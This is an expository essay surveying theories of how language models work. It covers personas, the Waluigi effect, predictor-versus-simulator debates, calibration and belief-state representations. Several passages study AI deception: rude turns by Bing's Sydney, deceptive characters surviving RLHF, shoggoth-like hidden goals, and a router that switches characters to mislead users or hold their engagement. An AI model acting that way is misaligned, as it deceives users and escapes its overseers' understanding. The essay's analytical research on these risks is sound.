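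Andreas's encyclopedia has the same structure. An O-type author can write anything that an A-type author can, and a single proposition found only in B permanently rules out an A-type author. Yet 36% of the sampled articles were recognisably O-type, close to the third of the training articles that O-type authors had written, so the network drifted little towards them. But the articles were only ten propositions long, whereas Nardo's conjecture concerns long conversations.

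A real model could depart from exact updating in ways that help the argument. For example, if it always sees the opening prompt but only the last ten replies, the rebel's weight never falls below about 0.06. Each reply then has a 0.3% chance of revealing him, which makes a rebellion about 96% likely over 1,000 replies. But ten replies after the outburst, the model would no longer see it, and the sincere Bob could return.

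Nardo also describes the model as interpolating between the logits of the different characters, but this would give the rebel much less influence. Suppose the sincere Bob would praise croissants once in a million replies. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, averaging probabilities makes praise about 0.5% likely, while averaging logits makes it only about three in a million, because the sincere Bob's very low probability pulls the result down. The argument therefore depends on averaging probabilities.

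The essay's observational evidence comes from Microsoft's Bing chatbot (Sydney), which in early 2023 sometimes turned rude or hostile during conversations. In a collection of examples, Nardo found no case in which it became friendly again. But people compiled the collection to show the chatbot behaving badly, so they may have left out conversations in which it did.

Nardo further argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people rate highly, cannot remove deceptive waluigis, because they give the approved replies. This holds only for a character who behaves well in every situation that training covers, since one who slipped occasionally would become less likely with each penalty. *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, an online response to the essay, separately objects that training for a simple desirable property should not make its opposite easier to elicit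 if both are already common in the training text. For example, a base model can already write both polite and rude people, so training it to be polite would do little to help a user elicit the rude ones.

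## The view that the loss does not reveal what is inside

Even if a network predicts text as if it were working out who is writing, very different mechanisms could produce the same predictions. Sceptics therefore hold that neither a low loss nor lifelike characters can show how the network works. They disagree about what might be inside. Some think a good predictor need not resemble the people it predicts. Others suspect that its working parts are much smaller than a character, or that it could pursue goals that belong to none of its characters.

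### One distribution, many possible sources

Suppose the members of a forum answer a series of unrelated yes-or-no questions, and a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5 as a member's first answer. The members might all be undecided about everything, or half might always say yes and the other half always no. The loss on the first answer is 0.69 nats either way.

We can distinguish these forums by the correlations between answers. A second "Yes" follows the first half the time if the members are undecided and every time if they are stubborn. A model that had learned that stubborn members repeat their answers would have no loss on their later answers. The table gives the probability of an unbroken run of "Yes" for four invented forums.

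| Members of the forum | One "Yes" | Two in a row | Three in a row | Four in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All undecided | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Half always say yes, half always no | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half say yes 90% of the time, half 10% | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.365 | 0.328 |
| 32% always say yes, 32% always no, 36% undecided | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.365 | 0.343 |

The forums in the last two rows have quite different members, but any given sequence of three answers has the same probability in both. The probabilities differ only from the fourth answer onwards. After "Yes, Yes, No", for example, the next answer is "Yes" with probability 0.82 in the forum of 90% and 10% members. In the forum of stubborn and undecided members it is 0.5, because only an undecided member could have given those three answers. A researcher who can read the model's probabilities would see the difference immediately.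 Someone who can only sample answers could count how often a set of four answers splits evenly, which happens about 5% of the time in the first forum and 13.5% in the second, but might need a few hundred sets to tell the forums apart.

Someone who knew all the probabilities would still not know how a network computes them. For the forum of stubborn members, one network might infer from the first answer which kind of member is writing and predict the rest from that. Another might repeat the previous answer. The two networks would assign identical probabilities to any text from the forum, so their losses would be equal. A researcher could tell them apart with a text that no member would write, such as "Yes, Yes, No". The network that repeats would continue with "No", while the one that relies on the first answer would continue with "Yes". Researchers can also change a network's internal activity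 without changing the text, as Andreas did with his encyclopedia, and see which later answers change.

*Seven Perspectives on LLMs*, an online overview, makes the same distinction between black-box descriptions of a model, which concern only its inputs and outputs, and white-box descriptions, which concern its internal structure. It classifies both "next-token predictor" and "simulator" as black-box.

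### Predictors and the people they predict

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that a network trained on human writing need not work like a human writer, because predicting text is a different task from producing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, and one row reads "8633, 89, 97". Whoever compiled the list could choose two primes and multiply them, and an imitator could do the same, since it would only need to write some correct row. A model predicting this row from left to right is given the product first, so it has to factorise 8633 to predict the rest.

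Ordinary text can pose the same difficulty. The results section of a scientific paper depends on what happened in the laboratory, and a polished essay may have taken days to write. When people make mistakes, the model has to predict which ones. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to reproduce their errors on stage. Being able to do this doesn't make her as prone to error as the person she plays.

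He also rejects the idea of a powerful machine that can simulate anyone, guided by a simpler component that works out whom to simulate. He gives the example of someone making up nonsense words who says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Saying "mongo" takes no effort, but giving it a probability of 20% in advance would take extraordinary knowledge of the speaker. Identifying the speaker that precisely would be harder than speaking as they do. He concludes that GPTs, the family of language models behind ChatGPT, are neither imitators nor simulators, and that it would be surprising if they thought as humans do.

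In a reply to Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that GPT is best thought of as a predictor, and that "figure out who to simulate, then simulate them" is probably a poor description of how it works. But he argued that the loss does not settle whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what people write or by predicting what they write. One could test this by asking a model to forecast the outcome of a news story directly, then asking it to predict the reasoning of a person trying to forecast the same outcome. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying the steps of human reasoning.

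Christiano also doubted that much can be inferred about an imperfect predictor from the difficulty of perfect prediction. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move beforehand, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a program could win a third of its games without having learned anything about encryption.

Jan Kulveit, another researcher, made a similar objection about limited resources. Trying to predict winning lottery numbers reveals nothing about how people think, because they can't succeed. Likewise, a network with limited capacity would probably devote little of it to guessing "mongo". Kulveit added that the simplest way to predict someone's systematic errors is often to reproduce the process behind them. For example, a pupil who always forgets to carry will say that 47 + 38 is 75, and the easiest way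 to predict this is to add the numbers without carrying.

In the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky replied that he was opposing the belief that a system trained on human text cannot become more capable than humans. Kulveit agreed that this belief is wrong but still rejected parts of the argument. A later reviewer objected that the post's title and closing sentence make a claim about what GPTs are, while the argument establishes only what they are trained to do. This objection seems fair, since a loss that cannot show that a network works like a human also cannot show that it works differently. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws a parallel with people, whose brains can be described as predicting their next sensory input.

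Part of the dispute is about whether to call a language model a predictor or a simulator. One reply uses Nardo's distinction between "static GPT", the network that assigns probabilities to the next token, and "dynamic GPT", the process of repeatedly sampling a token and adding it to the text. The network can be a predictor while the sampling process is a simulator, so the labels don't conflict. But neither label specifies how the network computes its probabilities.

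### Units smaller than a persona

Some sceptics think the useful unit is a shallow circuit, a small piece of computation that recognises a pattern in the text and, within a few steps, adds a prediction to the residual stream. A language model would then resemble a huge, rather inexact look-up table. The architecture makes this somewhat plausible, because the network runs through its layers only once to predict each token. It can therefore do many calculations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence.

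On this view, the enthusiast who quotes *So Long, and Thanks for All the Fish* might depend on one circuit that completes famous titles, another that produces British spelling and a third that makes exclamation marks more likely. The departing colleague might use the same spelling circuit. "The enthusiast" would be a name for circuits that tend to be active together, and deleting any one of them would slightly damage several characters.

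The circuits may be hard to separate. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition (unrelated to the "superposition of simulacra"). *Seven Perspectives on LLMs* gives the example of a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens represented in only 1,000 dimensions, so each token cannot have its own dimension. Neurons can also share computations in this way, which makes it harder to determine what a given part of the network does.

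Competition could still occur between these smaller units. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an online essay, compares a base model to a market in which many simple algorithms, called traders, bet on what comes next. Traders that predict well gain money, which gives them more influence over the market's predictions. By the end of pretraining, traders that bet on gibberish have lost their money. Traders that expect a polite request to be answered with "Of course!" are still rich, as are traders that expect a sulky refusal. Post-training then transfers money from the traders that predict sulky replies to those that predict helpful ones.

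This is much like updating the weights on possible authors, except that a trader need not be an author. It could be a single regularity that applies to many characters, such as that people answer politely when asked politely. According to the essay, the comparison is incomplete because circuits in a language model are not independent from input to output. They all read from and write to the same residual stream, so the traders would also have to exchange information and bet on one another.

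*Against LLM Reductionism* cites evidence that language models learn general algorithms and use representations of the world. This evidence counts against the idea that a model only retrieves what it has memorised, which the look-up-table picture can suggest. Shallow circuits could be compatible with the evidence if they build on one another. A model that writes out its reasoning can use each result as input for the next step, so a long calculation may have properties that none of its pieces has.

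For the same reason, developers may not be able to make a model safe just by weakening its bad circuits one at a time, though some people conclude that they could. Recalling a company's staff list and writing a friendly email are each harmless, but together they can produce a phishing attack.

### Goals outside every character

A goal that a model pursues may not belong to any of its characters. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities, with the shoggoth, an alien monster behind a friendly mask, at one end. On this view, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. They compare it to an actor playing Hamlet who makes the prince call for higher pay for actors, although a shoggoth's motives might not be human at all. In an unfamiliar situation, the network might stop playing the Assistant entirely.

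In the operating-system picture, at the other end, only the simulated characters have goals. In the strict version, a post-trained network is still purely a predictor. In a looser version, the network can also have small additions, such as a filter that blocks sexual content whichever character is speaking, but these don't count as goals.

An intermediate possibility is that a router selects which character the model enacts. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, the router might learn to change characters until it found one that held the user's attention. The whole system would then pursue engagement even if no character cared about it. Marks and colleagues expect such a router to be simple compared with the characters it selects. It might fail in situations unlike those in training. The model would still behave like some character at any given moment.

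In the example of Alice and Bob, a router would only need to learn to replace Alice, who is well informed, with Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the 2024 Olympics come up. Neither character lies, so the deception would come from the router's rule.

A user could look for signs of this switch by asking about the 2024 Olympics and the 2022 football World Cup in the same message. A lying Alice should be able to name the World Cup winner, but Bob should not. If the model denied knowing about either event, that would point towards Bob. A correct answer about the World Cup would be harder to interpret, because the router might have switched back to Alice partway through the reply. Researchers would then have to check whether the network's internal activity represents the Olympic results while it writes the denial.

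There is some evidence against the strongest shoggoth view. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued as if the words were part of a programmer's notebook file, much as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. They report that, outside conversations, post-trained models usually show no more sign of coherent goals than base models do. They note exceptions, including the coin-flip result, which several of their pictures can explain. A shoggoth that was good at hiding its goals might continue the text in the same way, so the evidence counts mainly against one that doesn't hide them.

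Marks and colleagues also consider that a model's behaviour might come from a whole story it simulates, rather than from a character or a separate agent. In such a story, a sincerely helpful Assistant might be gradually corrupted, like the chemistry teacher in the television series *Breaking Bad*. The Assistant wouldn't intend this at the outset, so examining its intentions then would give no warning.

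Reasoning could be another mechanism outside the characters. The simplest procedure in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* is to write an answer, write "wait", produce a different answer, repeat this a few times and choose the best. This requires circuits that prevent repetition and compare answers with the question, and these circuits don't belong to any particular character. The character influences which answers the model proposes and which one it selects. In the essay's example, a robot wants to make coffee but a baby is in the way. A friendly Claude wouldn't propose kicking the baby aside, and would reject the idea if it came up.

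### Personas in much more capable systems

The same essay accepts the persona selection model for the sake of argument and still concludes that it will fail for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The training text contains no real example of a superintelligent AI, so a model that became superintelligent through reinforcement learning would have to extrapolate how a superintelligent Claude behaves, including how it judges choices that involve concepts no human has. The essay illustrates such a choice with invented words, asking what a virtuous Claude would think about "plorking humanity's greenge".

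People also have to extend their values to new situations, but they learn by a different process. The essay argues that even if Claude's values started out like a person's, intensive training on programming and mathematics problems would not develop them as reflection and experience would develop the person's. It argues that this difference would be disastrous because human values are complex and easily distorted.

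One reader of the essay objected that humans who greatly increased their own intelligence would have no benevolent superintelligence to copy either, so the comparison depends on how they did it. Another expected the motives instilled during training to persist as a model became more capable, and saw the danger as a character that had only pretended to have good values and would stop pretending once it was powerful enough. A third proposed using personas only to build trustworthy AI safety researchers of roughly human ability, who could then work on the harder problem.

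Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give networks more opportunity to develop goals outside their characters. They also expect that human-like characters may suit some tasks poorly, such as directly running hundreds of factories. But their impression was that the persona selection model remained as good a guide to behaviour during 2025 as before, although developers greatly expanded post-training that year. Newer models also learn from text about earlier assistants, which gives them more AI characters to draw on.

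### A model that contradicts itself

Marks and colleagues report a small case that can be used to compare the different views. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model that can write out its reasoning before it answers, "Is 3 + 5 = 8?" The model checked the sum in its reasoning and concluded that it was correct, but its answer began with "No" and called the sum incorrect. It immediately reversed itself, apologised for the confusion and ended by stating that the equation is true.

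If the network contains competing parts, one part might raise the probability of "No" at the start of such answers while another does the arithmetic. Suppose the first adds 3 to the logit of "No" and the second adds 2 to the logit of "Yes". If the two logits are otherwise equal, "No" has a probability of 0.73. After the opening word, the first part has no effect, and the arithmetic determines the rest of the answer. If this account is right, removing the first part would stop the false denials without harming the model's ability to add.

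A single predictor that updated its estimate exactly would be unlikely to produce the "No". Suppose it gives a weight of 0.9 to a knowledgeable assistant that would confirm the sum in its reasoning 99% of the time, and 0.1 to a contrarian that would do so 10% of the time. After the reasoning confirms the sum, the contrarian's weight falls to about 0.01. The later reversal is easier to explain, because a knowledgeable assistant that had just denied that 3 + 5 is 8 would probably correct the mistake.

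Marks and colleagues think the network was simulating a character badly. They observe a strong bias towards answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about basic arithmetic. They suggest the network has learned that the Assistant answers "No" to such questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions, but also that the Assistant is helpful and knowledgeable. They compare the result to an actor who has received inconsistent stage directions. The risk is that the same explanation could be given for almost any behaviour that doesn't fit a character.

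A sceptic would say that the transcript fits all these accounts and need not involve a character. Post-training might have left a shallow circuit that responds to the form of the question and favours "No", whatever the rest of the network has computed. Researchers could test this by adding a sentence that assures the model the question is not a trick. The false denials should become rarer if the bias comes from a character who suspects a trick, but should continue if it comes from a circuit that responds only to the form of the question.

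## Does cross-entropy training spread probability over many continuations?

The loss leaves open how a network works, but it does constrain the probabilities that the network produces. Suppose that in some context the text continues in way x with frequency p(x), and that the model gives this continuation probability q(x). The average loss is the cross-entropy −Σ p(x) ln q(x), which splits into two terms:

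−Σ p(x) ln q(x) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

The term −Σ p(x) ln p(x) is the entropy of the text. It depends only on the data, so training cannot reduce it. The remaining term is the KL divergence from data to model, KL(p‖q), which is zero if the model matches the data and positive otherwise. Training can therefore lower the loss only by lowering this divergence. In the earlier example of a text that continues one way 99 times in 100, the entropy is 0.056 nats and the overconfident model's loss is 0.092, so its KL divergence is 0.036.

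The same equation holds for whole continuations, because a passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and its loss is the sum of their losses.

### When the direction of the divergence matters

The divergence from model to data, KL(q‖p), averages over the model's output instead of the data. Both divergences reach zero only when p and q are equal, so the choice between them affects the optimum only if the model cannot match the data exactly.

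Suppose the data contain four continuations with frequencies of 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01, and only two models are available. The uniform model gives each continuation a probability of 0.25. The peaked model gives 0.97 to one of the common continuations and 0.01 to each of the other three.

| | Uniform model | Peaked model |
|---|---|---|
| KL from data to model | 0.60 | 1.57 |
| KL from model to data | 1.27 | 0.62 |
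| Loss on the data | 1.39 | 2.36 |
| Entropy of the model's own output | 1.39 | 0.17 |

The peaked model has a high divergence from data to model because it gives a probability of only 0.01 to a continuation that occurs 49% of the time. That continuation alone contributes 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.01), or 1.91 nats, and the other common continuation offsets only 0.33 of this. The underestimated continuation has little effect on the divergence from model to data, because the peaked model rarely produces it. This second divergence is higher for the uniform model, because that model produces the two rare continuations half the time.

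Cross-entropy training is mass-covering, so it would pick the uniform model. Minimising the divergence from model to data, KL(q‖p), is mode-seeking and would pick the peaked one. Some papers call these two objectives zero-avoiding and zero-forcing, because KL(p‖q) is infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything that occurs, and KL(q‖p) is infinite if the model gives any probability to something that never occurs.

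The uniform model covers all four continuations but is inaccurate, since half of its output consists of continuations that make up 2% of the data. If a model with the correct four probabilities were available, minimizing either divergence would select it, so the preference for covering should matter less as models become better able to fit the text.

Most long passages appear only once in a training corpus, and the loss on such a passage is lowest when the model gives its one continuation a probability of one. A large enough network could memorise the passage if trained on it often enough. A network spreads probability over alternatives because it uses the same weights for many similar passages, which continue in different ways. The spread therefore depends on how the network generalises as well as on the loss.

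### Base models in human conversation

Kang and colleagues measured how closely models match what people write next in a conversation. They compared base models with post-trained versions of the same models on five collections of dialogue: Reddit threads, two sets of chats between people and AI systems (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat), and two sets in which people had a task to complete (MultiWOZ and DialOp). MultiWOZ involved finding places and making bookings in Cambridge, and DialOp involved planning a day out. Each model wrote eight versions of a human speaker's next turn. The base models continued the transcript, while the post-trained models received an instruction to continue as the user.

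The main measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 is the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If a model has learned the human distribution, its perplexity should be about the same on human turns as on its own. The table gives the range across six pairs of models with 7 to 24 billion parameters.

| Collection | Base model, human text | Base model, own text | Post-trained, human text | Post-trained, own text |
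|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 10.7–14.7 | 16.5–23.3 | 13.4–129.9 | 2.8–10.4 |
| WildChat | 3.6–4.3 | 5.4–9.8 | 4.1–7.0 | 1.6–9.5 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 3.3–4.0 | 6.2–7.9 | 4.3–13.2 | 2.0–5.0 |
| MultiWOZ | 4.9–5.5 | 5.7–7.9 | 5.1–72.2 | 1.5–3.7 |
| DialOp | 10.9–12.9 | 8.1–16.6 | 12.4–194.8 | 2.2–10.0 |

Kang and colleagues describe the base models' figures as near-parity, which is fair in comparison with most of the post-trained models. But outside DialOp, every base model's perplexity was 1.1 to 2.5 times as high on its own text as on human text. This suggests that base models spread their probability somewhat too widely.

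A model can have the same perplexity on the data and on its own output without matching the data well. The uniform model in the four-continuation example has a perplexity of 4 on both, although it gives the two rare continuations far too much probability. The peaked model has a perplexity of 10.6 on the data and 1.2 on its own output, a pattern similar to that of many post-trained models.

A second, stricter measure, MAUVE, groups replies by meaning and compares how human and model replies are distributed over the groups. A model scores lower if it leaves out kinds of reply that people give or adds kinds that they don't, and a score of 1 means the two sets are indistinguishable. On Reddit and the two collections of AI chats, the base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, except Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 0.86 and 0.82 on the chats. On the two task-based collections, they scored only 0.46 to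 0.71. Post-trained models usually scored lower than their base versions, although on MultiWOZ two of the six scored slightly higher.

Kang and colleagues also estimated how many of the eight replies to the same context effectively differed in meaning. The averages were 4.9 to 6.5 for base models and 2.3 to 5.5 for post-trained ones. Base models therefore varied their replies more, but the collections contain only one human reply per context, so these figures don't show whether base models vary their replies as much as people would.

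The DialOp conversations show one mismatch between post-trained models and people. Each user had a private list of preferences for the trip, such as outdoor seating. When the other speaker opened by asking how the user was, the human's reply and a base model's reply both said the user was fine. The post-trained model's reply said the user was in town for the day and wanted places that were COVID-friendly and had outdoor seating. An automatic annotator found 0.9 preferences per turn in the human text, 0.9 to 1.2 in the base models' text and 2.8 to 6.6 in the post-trained models' text. Part of this gap arises because the post-trained models copied the list's wording, which made their preferences easier to detect.

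Kang and colleagues report that even base models, which can produce many typical human mistakes and false beliefs, usually do so less often than people. They also report that base models struggle to write as someone who knows less than the models do.

### Calibration over meanings

Factual questions, unlike most human conversation, have a correct answer, which allows a different test. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, applied this idea to the meaning of a model's answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same thing. If 35 of the 50 answers to "What is the capital of France?" mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. A calibrated model's most common answer is right on 70% of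 the questions where its confidence in that answer is 70%.

Pretraining never scores whole answers by their meaning, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the loss still indirectly encourages base models to be calibrated in this way. Suppose that when a model puts 70% probability on its most common answer, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of that answer until they add up to 60%, and raising everything else in proportion, would reduce the model's average loss by about 0.02 nats per question. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They also assume, with only partial proofs, that pretraining finds such improvements whenever they are easy for the network to learn.

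To make the adjustment, a network must change its probabilities starting with the first word of the answer, so it needs some information about which answer it is likely to give before it begins writing it. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that base models would be well calibrated when they answered directly but perhaps not when they had to reason first, because a model often cannot predict the result of a long calculation.

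The study included more than 650 evaluations, using four sets of mathematics and trivia questions and models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. When base models wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems, they were underconfident. On school-level problems, for example, the most common answer was almost always right, but too few of the samples gave that answer.

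A comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues also supports the claim that the loss is responsible. They tested three versions of a Mistral model: the base model, one trained further on instructions with cross-entropy, and one that developers had then trained with a different loss to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. The last was clearly overconfident, while the other two were better calibrated.

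These results concern only the probability of the most common answer. A calibrated model could still divide the remaining 30% among the alternatives in the wrong proportions. Fifty samples are also far too few to estimate how often the model gives an answer that should appear once in a thousand samples.

### Rare text and nonsense

Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a language model always gives some probability to text that nobody would write. The loss penalizes this only weakly. Suppose a model matches human text perfectly except that it puts 1% of its probability on nonsense tokens at every step. This raises its loss by only 0.01 nats per token, but a sample of 200 tokens will contain at least one nonsense token 87% of the time.

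Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MIXCE*, call this over-generalisation. They attribute it partly to noise in the training text, since a model that gives probability to everything in the text also gives probability to the errors. They also cite Hewitt and colleagues (2022), who assumed that a language model's distribution is the true distribution plus a nearly uniform "smoothing" distribution. The 1% of nonsense in the example corresponds to the smoothing distribution.

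Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so it is hard to check how accurately models estimate the probabilities of rare ones. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by creating an artificial language. They trained a version of GPT-2 on web text and treated its output as the language, so they knew the true probability of every sequence. They then trained new models on a million sequences sampled from this language and compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 further samples.

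The new models underestimated the probability of most of these sequences. Some underestimation was inevitable, because the average shortfall in log-probability on such samples is the KL divergence from data to model, which is positive for any imperfect model. The more informative result is that the shortfall was greater for rarer sequences. The models also overestimated the probability of ill-formed sequences, which LeBrun and colleagues made by altering real ones. A mode-seeking model would instead have moved the missing probability to the most common sequences. Training had therefore spread probability widely, but some of it went to ill-formed sequences. More training data reduced the problem without eliminating it.

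Those models were small by current standards. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested base models from four families with up to 72 billion parameters. They compared the entropy of each model's output with its loss on human text. The two would be equal for a perfect model, but the entropy was higher, and the gap widened as the generated text grew longer. On Wikipedia articles and short stories, the largest models were almost as badly affected as the smallest. On code, larger models did moderately better.

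Cao and colleagues suggest that a model occasionally produces a token it has rarely seen, then makes more errors as it continues from the unfamiliar text. They analysed a simplified version in which the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. With m tokens of training data, the chance of generating a token that appeared only once in training falls roughly as m^(1/α − 1). For the code they studied, α was about 1.5, so ten times as much data would cut this chance by more than half. For the stories, α was about 1.1, so the same increase would cut it by about a fifth. The measured trends were close to these predictions, but Cao and colleagues say that confirming the relationship would take more than three datasets.

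Programs that generate text commonly exclude the least likely tokens to prevent such errors. This improves the text but also removes genuine rare continuations. Cao and colleagues prove that one could in principle lower the entropy without raising the loss, by adjusting each token's probability according to how uncertain the text after it is likely to be. Their procedure requires too much computation to use, but the proof suggests that a model can cover rare text without producing nonsense.

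### Coverage of good answers

A model can also have a low average loss while giving almost no probability to important continuations. Suppose 1% of the answers to a hard problem in the training text are correct. Model A puts 18% of its probability on nonsense and otherwise matches the text, so it gives correct answers a total probability of 0.0082. Model B produces no nonsense but gives correct answers a total probability of only 0.00001. The KL divergence from data to model is 0.20 nats for A and 0.06 for B, so B has the lower loss. Yet 200 samples from A have an 81% chance of including a correct answer, compared with 0.2% for B.

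*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure that distinguishes these cases. For a chosen number N, it is the fraction of answers drawn from the data to which the model gives at most 1/N of their probability in the data. With N = 100, the measure is 1% for model B and zero for model A. It counts only severe omissions, whereas KL divergence averages the log of the ratio between the two probabilities over all answers, so many small improvements can outweigh a severe omission.

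In an experiment on graph reasoning problems, Chen and colleagues found that KL divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. When a model had many attempts at each problem, coverage predicted its success better than KL divergence did.

Conversely, a model with a very high loss can have good coverage. For example, if a coin lands heads once in a thousand tosses, a sample of 100 tosses will probably contain no heads. A model fitted to that sample would give heads a probability of zero, so its KL divergence would be infinite, even though the outcome it omits occurs only 0.1% of the time. Long texts cause a milder version of this problem, because small errors on each token add up in the total divergence even if the model leaves out very little.

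Chen and colleagues prove that fitting a model with cross-entropy tends to produce good coverage, and that coverage can improve faster than the loss itself. This supports the view that pretraining preserves many possible continuations. But the proof assumes that one of the available models matches the data exactly, and good coverage of the training text does not guarantee that the model will produce correct answers missing from that text.

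### Training with a different loss

If the loss is responsible for the spread, changing it should change how models distribute their probability. Zhang and colleagues tried a loss that combines the usual cross-entropy with its reverse, where P is the distribution of human text, Q is the model's, and η sets the balance:

−η × E_P[ln Q(x)] − (1 − η) × E_Q[ln P(x)]

The added term penalises the model for producing text that people would be unlikely to write. On its own, it would make the model always produce the single most likely text. Nobody can calculate P for human text, so Zhang and colleagues use an approximation that multiplies the correction for each training token by η + (1 − η)q, where q is the probability the model gave that token.

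Ordinary cross-entropy raises the correct token's logit by 0.5 if the token's probability was 0.5, and by 0.99 if it was 0.01. With the altered loss at η = 0.1, for example, the increases are 0.28 and 0.11. The unexpected token gets the smaller correction, so training does less to make the model cover unusual text.

They used this loss to fine-tune GPT-2 models on three kinds of English text. When they sampled without excluding any tokens, these models produced text closer to human text in diversity than models fine-tuned with ordinary cross-entropy did, and human judges preferred it. When they excluded unlikely tokens using a carefully chosen threshold, the two kinds of model produced similar text. This suggests that the ordinary models already predicted common continuations well and that much of the difference was in the probabilities given to unlikely ones.

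In *Diversity or Precision?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the loss used to pretrain models with 1 to 20 billion parameters. One setting strengthened the correction for the true token and another weakened it, by amounts that depended on the probability the model gave that token. By their formula, a true token with a probability of 0.5 gets a correction about 14% stronger in the first setting and 18% weaker in the second. At a probability of 0.01, the corrections change by only 1% or 2%.

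The stronger corrections produced models with more concentrated predictions than the weaker ones did, but the models reached similar perplexities. This is perhaps not surprising, since both settings left the penalty for missing a rare token almost unchanged. Models with about the same loss can therefore differ in how widely they spread their probability. Wu and colleagues also found that the more concentrated models learned mathematics better in later reinforcement learning, although one might expect a more varied model to have more solutions to explore.

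A more radical change is to reward correct guesses instead of using log-probabilities. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) studies rewards for predictions that match the true next text. If only matches counted, a model would do best by always choosing the most likely token. After "So long and thanks for", always choosing "all" would be right 44% of the time, but sampling the four words at their true frequencies would be right only 33% of the time. Such a reward would therefore remove the spread that cross-entropy preserves. These objectives remain unusual. *RLP* (2025), which adds a reward for reasoning before a prediction, still describes next-token prediction as the dominant way to pretrain language models.

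### From spread to sources and parts

Good evidence supports the claim that base models spread substantial probability over many continuations. They also roughly match the variety of human replies in open conversation, and are well calibrated about the answers they give most often. The claim is weaker for rare continuations, because models tend to give real text too little probability and nonsense too much. A low loss does not guarantee that a model has retained any particular rare behaviour.

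This kind of spread does not establish *source-tracking*. A model may divide its probability because it lacks information, not because different authors would write different things. For example, it can give 70% probability to one date for a battle and 30% to another even if the historians it learned from agreed on the date. It also gives some probability to nonsense, which doesn't correspond to any author.

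Even the high MAUVE scores don't settle the question. MAUVE pools all the replies and ignores which conversation each came from, so a model that gave every reply in the wrong conversation could receive the same score. Such a model would reproduce the variety of human speakers without representing who was speaking in each conversation.

Mass-covering also does not support the idea of *separate parts*. If a network has enough capacity to match the text, both directions of KL divergence lead to the same predictions, so mass-covering makes no difference. With less capacity, the loss may favour a blurred compromise, like the uniform model, over a faithful copy of one author that leaves out the others. Only a network with enough capacity for every author could contain a faithful imitator of each, and the loss would be just as low if the imitators all shared the same weights.

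## Whether models keep weighted beliefs about who is writing

A Bayesian predictor keeps a posterior, a set of updated weights on the possible sources, such as the three authors in the moon-landing example. To show that a network does something similar, researchers have to find quantities in its internal activity that match the correct weights and show that changing those quantities changes the predictions accordingly.

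Nobody can calculate the correct weights for ordinary text, because nobody has a list of its possible authors. The most exact tests therefore use toy models, small networks trained on artificial sequences whose hidden source the experimenters designed. Evidence from base models and from instruction-tuned models, which have also had post-training, is less exact.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

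Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, worked with hidden Markov models, which are simple machines that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. One example has three states and repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A reader who joins partway through doesn't know whether the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random digit comes next, so they give each a weight of 1/3.

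Suppose the reader then sees a 0. It could be the fixed 0, in which case a 1 is due, or it could be the random digit, in which case a 0 is due. The first explanation is twice as likely, because the random digit is 0 only half the time. The general rule for this updating is

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

Here η is the row of current weights, and T(x) is a table of the probabilities that each state emits token x and moves to each other state. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the new weights, and dividing by that sum makes them sum to one.

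| Digits seen | Weight on "0 is due" | Weight on "1 is due" | Weight on "random digit is due" | Probability that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Because the three weights add up to one, each row can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal weights. With more than three states, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional shape called a simplex.

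The last two rows give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the one after it. If the next digit is a 0, the digit after that must be 0 in the first of these rows and 1 in the second. A network that kept only its next-token prediction would discard this difference and so have a higher loss one step later.

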